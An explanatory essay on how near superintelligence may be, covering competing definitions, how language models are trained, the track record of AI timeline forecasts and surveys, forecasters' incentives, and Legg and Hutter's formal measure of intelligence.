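# Are superintelligent machines near, and how does machine intelligence differ from human intelligence?

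## What is superintelligence, and what exactly is in dispute?

Superintelligence is hypothetical machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. No machine had reached it by December 2026. Many leading AI companies aim to build it within the coming decade, but people who follow the field disagree about how close they are, with estimates ranging from about a year to several decades. People also disagree about whether existing systems are an early form of human intelligence or something different in kind that does some of the same work. The two disputes are easy to confuse, partly because both depend on what "intelligence" means and partly because people who argue about dates are often predicting different milestones.

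### Definitions of superintelligence

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ..." (quoted by the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity*, 2010). Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion".

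The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularize the term "superintelligence". In his 2014 book of that name, he defined it as any intellect whose mental abilities greatly exceed those of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills.

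Many people now encounter the term through the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The petition describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use a stricter definition, reserving the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do.

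| Definition | Breadth | Margin | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Far better | Any one person, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | Much smarter | The best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better | Humans, not further specified |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better | All humans |
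| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Virtually all tasks and domains | A clear step above | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts |

The breadth of the definition probably affects forecasts most, because current systems' abilities are so uneven. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV in October 2026 that AI capabilities are "spiky", with models already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still able to fall short in common sense. If a definition covers all tasks, the date depends on the last ability machines acquire, whereas a definition that covers most tasks allows for a few remaining weaknesses. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how far AI has progressed and where it is heading, yet name dates years apart because they define superintelligence differently.

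Definitions also differ on how far a superintelligence must surpass humans. In his 2016 encyclopedia entry *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain. A "par-human" machine does about as well as most people. A "weakly superhuman" one beats all people most of the time, and most people all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" one beats everybody by a significant margin, and an "optimal" one performs as well as possible. The optimal grade covers cases like noughts and crosses, where a perfect player still cannot beat a careful human, so a superintelligence need not win at everything. Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A machine that beat the best specialist in every field by a clear but modest margin could be strongly superhuman by Yudkowsky's definition and still not be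 superintelligent by Chalmers's.

Definitions also differ on which humans a superintelligence must outperform. The petition's phrase "all humans" can mean each person individually or everyone working together. The physicist Max Tegmark prefers the second reading, at least as a clear case. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he gives the example of an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, smarter than "all 8 billion of us" together. The superintelligence Genewein and colleagues describe would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and it would work perhaps ten times faster. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from first building a superintelligence and having it solve the problem, as people with unlimited time and tools could.

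This differs greatly from Good's comparison with a single clever person. Companies and scientific communities already do things that no individual can, and Bostrom (in 1998) had to exclude them from his definition because they are not intellects, since nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A machine could satisfy Good's definition and still be less capable than a large research institute.

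### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower target than superintelligence, usually means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks at about human level. Authors differ on which humans and which tasks they mean. Genewein and colleagues mean the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mean one well-educated adult, not the pooled knowledge and skill of all such adults. Others define AGI by the work a machine can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces one economic definition to OpenAI's founding charter, and points out that it leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" of them means. Expert surveys often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least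 as well as a typical person.

A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. For example, it might do most paid office work but lack an educated adult's ability to keep learning from experience, which is one of the ten abilities Hendrycks and colleagues list. They say that their measure does not directly predict automation.

Some authors think the notion is confused. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to count or how to add them up. The online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through Bostrom's book, similarly noted that almost everyone once worked in farming, so if "human-level" means replacing most people in their jobs, farm machinery may have reached that level long ago. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization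 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, doubt that human beings are general. They would drop AGI as a goal in favour of systems that learn to outperform people at particular important tasks.

The objections seriously weaken any claim that AGI arrived, or will arrive, on a particular day. They weaken the idea of superintelligence less, because a machine that beats every person at a task also beats the typical person, however "typical" is defined. Superintelligence can therefore be defined without agreement on what an average human is, though it still requires agreement on a list of tasks.

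AGI and superintelligence are also less separate than their names suggest. Current models already exceed people in many respects without being general, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, though not at every task.

### How a current system is made

Most of the argument about machine intelligence now concerns language models and the agents that developers build from them. A language model is a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes such a network as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its "weight", and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, which produces abilities that nobody programmed by hand.

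The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text. Developers collect an immense amount of material from across the internet, most importantly human writing, and filter out duplicates and some harmful content. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To predict well, the network has to learn a great deal about grammar, facts, styles and lines of argument, but the resulting "base model" only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

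To turn this model into an assistant, developers first train it further on demonstrations, which are examples of requests with suitable responses. Demonstrations teach the model how to respond, but not which of two acceptable responses is better, so developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, within limits that preserve the model's ability to write coherently.

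A newer kind of reinforcement learning replaces the human judge with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and it earns a reward if a program finds that the answer is right or the code runs correctly. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rewarded only correct answers in the right format and used no data on human preferences, and the model came to work through problems in long written chains of reasoning. The same guide calls training with checkable rewards the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, that models learn form from demonstrations, taste from preference rankings, and judgment from checkable rewards.

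The first stage of training measures success by how well a model predicts what some person wrote. The last kind uses checkable rewards, which depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model can earn them with a solution that nobody has written down. Even the first stage no longer relies only on human writing. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 partly on data that other models had generated, then fine-tuned it towards values the company had set out in a written constitution. The common description of these systems as predictors of human text therefore fits the start of their training but leaves out the later stages.

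Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it act repeatedly and use tools, such as a web browser, a code editor and a store of notes. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and decides what to do next, and it may continue for many steps with little human oversight.

The best systems of late 2026 can do work of this sort that would earn a human specialist a reputation. The feats that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Another system found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted the repairs.

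### Two questions

Results like these bear much more directly on when machines will outperform people than on whether machines have intelligence of the human kind. The first question is about what a system can do, and people can in principle answer it by setting tasks and comparing results. The second is about how the system came by its abilities, whether it understands what it produces, and perhaps whether it has any experience at all. The philosopher Daniel Andler makes a related distinction between two aims of AI research, to make a stand-in that does some of the work of human intelligence and to make something that is the same in kind.

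Chalmers separates the question of what a machine can do from the question of whether it has a mind. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that even a faithful emulation of a human brain might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but to discuss superintelligence he defines intelligence as behaviour and the disposition to behave in certain ways. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent, a claim Searle could accept while still denying that such systems think.

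Since each question has at least two answers, there are four positions to take, and people have held all of them or something close.

Good thought that ultraintelligent machines were coming soon and would work somewhat as people do. Chalmers reports that Good expected one by 2000. Good believed that building one would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He meant his theory of the brain to explain part of the machine's behaviour as well.

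Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects superintelligence soon. The AI Futures Project, which he leads, puts it one to ten years away, according to CBS News. But he speaks of "a new artificial species". The phrase comes from a warning about who would control such systems, so it is weak evidence of a worked-out view of their minds. Still, the view that machines could surpass people while remaining unlike them is easy to support. Genewein and colleagues note that a digital system can copy itself exactly, including its memories, and that the copies can pool what they learn almost directly. Humans can do neither, and both abilities would help a machine outperform people without making it any more like them.

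In 2010, Chalmers took nearly the opposite view. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Yet he saw no barrier in principle to a machine with a mind like ours, because he believed that a system that duplicated both our outputs and our internal computational structure would also duplicate the important inner aspects of mentality.

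The physicist Roger Penrose argued, as Chalmers recounts, that human thought depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. If he is right, an ordinary computer will never match the human mind, and whatever it does achieve will come from a different kind of process. Many people who doubt that superintelligence is near make no such claim. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, for example, told CBS News in September 2026 that current systems are "nowhere near" matching the general capabilities of humans. Her remark was about what the systems can do, and a person could agree with it while holding any view about the nature of machine thought.

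The two questions are logically independent, but in practice people's answer to one often depends on their answer to the other. Someone who believes that certain tasks, such as raising a child or settling a family quarrel, require humanlike understanding will expect machines without it to remain worse than humans at them. Under a definition as broad as Good's, that belief alone is enough reason to think superintelligence is a long way off.

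## What have experts predicted, and how reliable have they been?

People have published dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed that we can check them. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Several pioneers expected machines to match human intelligence as a whole before 2000, and they were wrong by at least 25 years. Since about 2021, forecasters predicting particular abilities, especially in mathematics, have mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

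### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they could do hardly any of it. In 1958 Simon and a colleague, Allen Newell, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost thirty years later than they had predicted.

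Good, also writing in 1965, was more careful than Simon, saying only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by 2000. No such machine appeared, but someone who calls an event slightly more likely than not should expect to be wrong nearly half the time, so Good's miss is weaker evidence of bad judgment than Simon's.

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it was created before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 is still four years away.

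In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in typed conversation, in 2029. He predicted that the "singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humans combined, would come in 2045. Neither date has arrived. Researchers have claimed for years that AI systems already pass the test, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls it a test of human gullibility. Kurzweil's date for the test may have been too late, and passing it may still be little evidence for his 2045 prediction.

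The failed predictions of Simon and Good do not by themselves show that the field is habitually optimistic. Until human-level AI exists, a prediction can fail only when its date passes, so every failed prediction will be one that was too early, however skilled the forecasters are. The famous predictions were also not typical of expert opinion. In a survey that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in the 1970s, most of the computer scientists who answered thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but few people quote them.

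### Armstrong and Sotala's study

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looks beyond famous cases to 257 predictions about AI, which two other researchers had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a group of experts' estimates. A survey of dozens of people therefore counted the same as one person's essay.

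The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. They still clustered somewhat. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 placed AI between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing. One explanation is that such a date lets researchers take credit for working on something important, with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

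Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column, and both of them agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, but they had taken it to record whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, several people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

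Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. AGI researchers placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Wishful thinking may explain why AGI researchers and futurists so often expect AI in about twenty years, but people who already believe AGI is near are also more likely to choose those careers.

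None of this measures the predictions' accuracy, because AGI has not arrived. Research on expertise gives a better reason to distrust them. Experts judge well when they make similar judgments repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict when AGI will arrive get no such feedback, and may die before their predictions can be checked.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", in which sustained work and money bring fairly predictable gains, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the help of the company's Claude, as Common Dreams reported. The distinction still holds, but it now gives less support to people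 who infer that AGI must be far off because it needs new ideas. Years of grind in building language models have now produced insights in mathematics, and might do the same in AI research.

A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five well-known cases, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Kurzweil's forecasts from 1999. In Armstrong's summary, experts had generally been overconfident, and explicit models had done better than expert judgment.

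### Forecasts that proved too cautious

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks, with $5,000 in prizes for each. One was MATH, a collection of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had published. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. Professional forecasters expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022, but it was 50.3% (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*).

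The record score came out on the day the question closed, so the exact size of the miss is partly luck. But a team with a good record, which Steinhardt paid separately, had put the chance of a score that high, even in 2026, at only about one in four. Steinhardt had also thought the contest's MATH forecasts were bold, and at least one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do.

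Scores on the robustness benchmark, however, rose somewhat less than the forecasters expected. This benchmark tests whether a model can still recognise images altered to fool it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a larger tournament in 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI or "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. Participants predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and the specialists 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

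Both groups also gave low probabilities to what happened on three other AI questions. These mistakes were closely related, because all of them depended on how fast language models would improve. The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected carbon-capture machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

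A more recent miss concerns research mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). In September 2026, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluid flow.

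Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so this one outcome does not show that the panel forecast badly. Forecasts about AI and mathematics repeatedly erred in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of poor forecasting.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | Happened |
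| Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Happened in 2026 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

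The last five rows come from a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, predicted the events of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, much too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Earlier forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark scores, but people who had seen the surprises of 2022 to 2024 adjusted their predictions, at least for a year ahead.

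Half of those 421 people expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their results for 2025 do not show whether to believe them, because respondents who gave early dates for human-level AI did about as well on the year's questions as those who gave later ones. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no relation between accuracy on short-run questions and views about long-run risks, and individual participants did no better than a simple formula that extended current trends. Someone who predicts next year's scores well may therefore have no special insight into when superintelligence will arrive.

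Part of the reason is that a model's scores can improve without a matching gain in usefulness. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, said that models become more impressive at the pace expected by people who predict early dates, but more useful at the pace expected by people who predict late ones. Revenue has since grown faster than even the optimists in the survey expected, which is some evidence against his claim about usefulness.

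In mid-January 2026, a forecaster published predictions about AI. By early March, the one about the length of software tasks AI could complete looked clearly too conservative, the forecaster reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems have also become good forecasters. In 2022, Steinhardt judged them significantly worse than people at predicting events. In a contest in the summer of 2026, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

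### What surveys have found, and how wording moves the answers

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023, before developers had built the reasoning models and agents of the past two years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, respondents to the same question had given 2060, a date that had moved by only one year since 2016.

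The survey is still useful because it shows how the wording of a question affects the answers. The researchers asked some respondents about "all tasks" and others about "all occupations". An occupation consists of tasks, so the answers should be close, but respondents gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers also gave some people future years and asked for the probability by each, and gave others probabilities and asked for the years. Those given years put a 50% chance of machines surpassing humans at all tasks 34 years away, while those given probabilities put it 17 years away.

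Such differences suggest that most respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked. A headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" therefore reflects the wording of the question almost as much as the researchers' views. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes a more accurate summary that merges the two versions of the question, giving a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The change from one year to the next is more trustworthy than the date itself, because the wording stayed the same. Something in the twelve months that included the release of ChatGPT moved researchers' answers by 13 years.

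LEAP has replaced this survey as the best regular source. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy institutes. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they answered a question that used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system would have to outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

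In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while superforecasters expect it in 2047. Because these dates assume that it happens before 2100, the experts' overall chance by 2050 is only about 40% (an 80% chance that it happens, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does).

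Experts on the panel rated how important AI is likely to be in 2040. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a technology of the century, on the same level as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

One forecast in the same survey became dated quickly. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure at the start was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

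LEAP has also had a problem with wording. For one question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post by a critic, points out that the institute then presented the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These quantities are different, because a panelist could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and also certain that those people would be wrong. The institute changed the wording of the result, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem because panelists give a probability directly.

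Self-selected forecasters give earlier dates than panels of invited experts. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, nearly 2,000 forecasts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033 as of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Some of the gap between 2033 and 2050 comes from definitions, since Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions of its own. All these figures predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so experts would probably now expect AGI sooner.

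### The spread of forecasts at the end of 2026

The people who speak most often in public cover a wider range than the panels do.

| Who | When | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk and Sam Altman | Summer 2026 | The "singularity" has arrived |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | Superintelligence possible in 12 to 18 months |
| Alexandr Wang | November 2026 | Superintelligence "is arriving"; no year |
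| AI Futures Project | September 2026 | Superintelligence in one to ten years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation, median 2040 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Gary Marcus | Summer 2026 | No singularity this decade |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI years away, perhaps a decade |

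The boldest predictions are the hardest to test. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Musk then announced its arrival, and Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed a few weeks later. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that none of them had defined the word. Observers could look for evidence of a singularity if it means a point beyond which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, but if it means only that progress feels very fast, almost any outcome would fit the claim. Seth told Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are.

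Turner named a period that can be checked by spring 2028. But in the NDTV interview Turner said only that superintelligence "could" be that close, so to refute the claim a critic would have to show that such an early arrival was never possible. Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in late November that humanity's actions "over the next year" would have great consequences, according to Common Dreams, but gave no date for superintelligence.

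Patel's forecast is more informative because it changed. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, citing the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

Erdil, an AI researcher who had earlier argued for timelines of several decades, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which was then a little over two years away. Anyone who plans only around Erdil's median would overlook that chance.

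A single date hides even more of the uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's forecast. In January 2026 its leader, Kokotajlo, gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. He is known for predicting early dates, but that range includes nearly all the dates in the table.

The sceptics' timelines are also closer to other experts' than their tone suggests. Marcus said that there would probably be no single moment that our descendants call the singularity, and that if there is one, it will not come this decade. Someone could accept that and still expect superintelligence in 2031. LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, but he said in 2024 that building systems that can do so would take years, if not a decade. That is much sooner than the 93 years that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey implied it would take to automate all occupations.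 Few prominent people in this debate now say that human-level AI is impossible or a century away.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' warnings of imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

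### Promises, money and interest

Many of the people who make these predictions gain something if others believe them. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and Van Lente, 2006) surveys sociological research on how such predictions work. The research starts from the idea that a statement about a technology's future also changes the present. If a researcher or company promises a result and funders believe it, the funders supply money, ambitious people take jobs in the field, and rivals join for fear of falling behind. Those who made the promise must then deliver something or lose their support.

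Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, came true partly because chip makers used it as a shared timetable and spent what was needed to keep to it. Other forecasts fail and leave a field with less money than before. Funders who had believed AI researchers' early forecasts withdrew in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods that researchers call "AI winters".

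AI companies fit the account well. They need vast sums for chips and compete for a small number of researchers, and a belief that superintelligence is close helps them raise money and recruit. *The Economist*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, suspected that some of the grandest claims came "with at least one eye on marketing". Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies were talking nonsense "to keep the hype afloat". Even a warning that a product might escape human control can help a company, because it implies that the product is powerful. The statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang did not say in his post that Meta would slow down, or that governments should make it do so.

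The same reasoning applies to campaigners for AI safety, who can attract donations, recruits and legislation more easily if superintelligence seems near. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, warned that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton in calling for a ban on superintelligence.

Sceptics also have something at stake. Marcus has spent years arguing in public that the field overrates its systems, and changing his mind would hurt his reputation. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company pursuing an alternative to language models, and investors are more likely to fund it if they think language models are approaching a limit. Academics who work on other methods compete with language-model researchers for grants and students.

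People's financial interests are also a poor guide to what they say about AI. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, so he seems to have good reason to encourage excitement. Yet he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", The Week reports. One could suggest a motive for that too, such as avoiding regulation, but if we can find a motive for whatever a person says, the motive doesn't help us decide whether the person is right.

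In January 2025 Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might do so in a year to a year and a half. In June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes and does not sell AI, said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many LEAP experts who gave low probabilities ignored Hassabis's remark or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. About twenty months after the remark, OpenAI's AI agents solved the problem he had meant, Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was much nearer the truth than the Clay Institute's president, despite his commercial interest in AI. Other predictions by people with a commercial interest have been badly wrong. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by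 the end of 2017, but no Tesla did so by then.

A speaker's stake in a claim is a good reason to discount it if it rests on their word alone, as with hints about an unreleased model, but not if it is a proof, benchmark result or revenue figure that outsiders can check. It is also a reason to ask the speaker for predictions that could embarrass them if wrong. Marcus has supplied some. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that an AGI should perform at least as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-worthy discoveries.

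## Can human and machine intelligence be placed on one scale?

People who say superintelligence is near usually picture a line with machines somewhere along it, people further on, and superintelligence beyond. If there is such a line, there should be a way to measure positions on it. Researchers have made several serious attempts, and all of them require deciding how much each kind of task should count. That decision matters a great deal at present because people are far better than AI systems at some tasks and far worse at others.

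### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most ambitious attempt is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter compared many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. They condensed them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

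The agent, π, can be a person, an animal or a program. The formula depends only on the actions the agent chooses, given everything it has observed so far, and not on what goes on inside it. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar if it is right.

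V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment to 1, which keeps the sum finite.

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, but a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The Σ means we add up the weighted rewards over every environment a computer could simulate.

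Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

The formula ranks Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue earns a very high reward at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment, favours the simple ones and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. They wondered whether people would score all that highly compared with some machine-learning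 programs, because human brains are specialised for information from human senses.

Nobody can calculate the sum. To find K for an environment, we would need to find the shortest program that describes it and rule out every shorter one. Some of those shorter programs never stop running, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are only slow. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the formula into a practical test. They called the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation could keep approaching the right value but never reach it.

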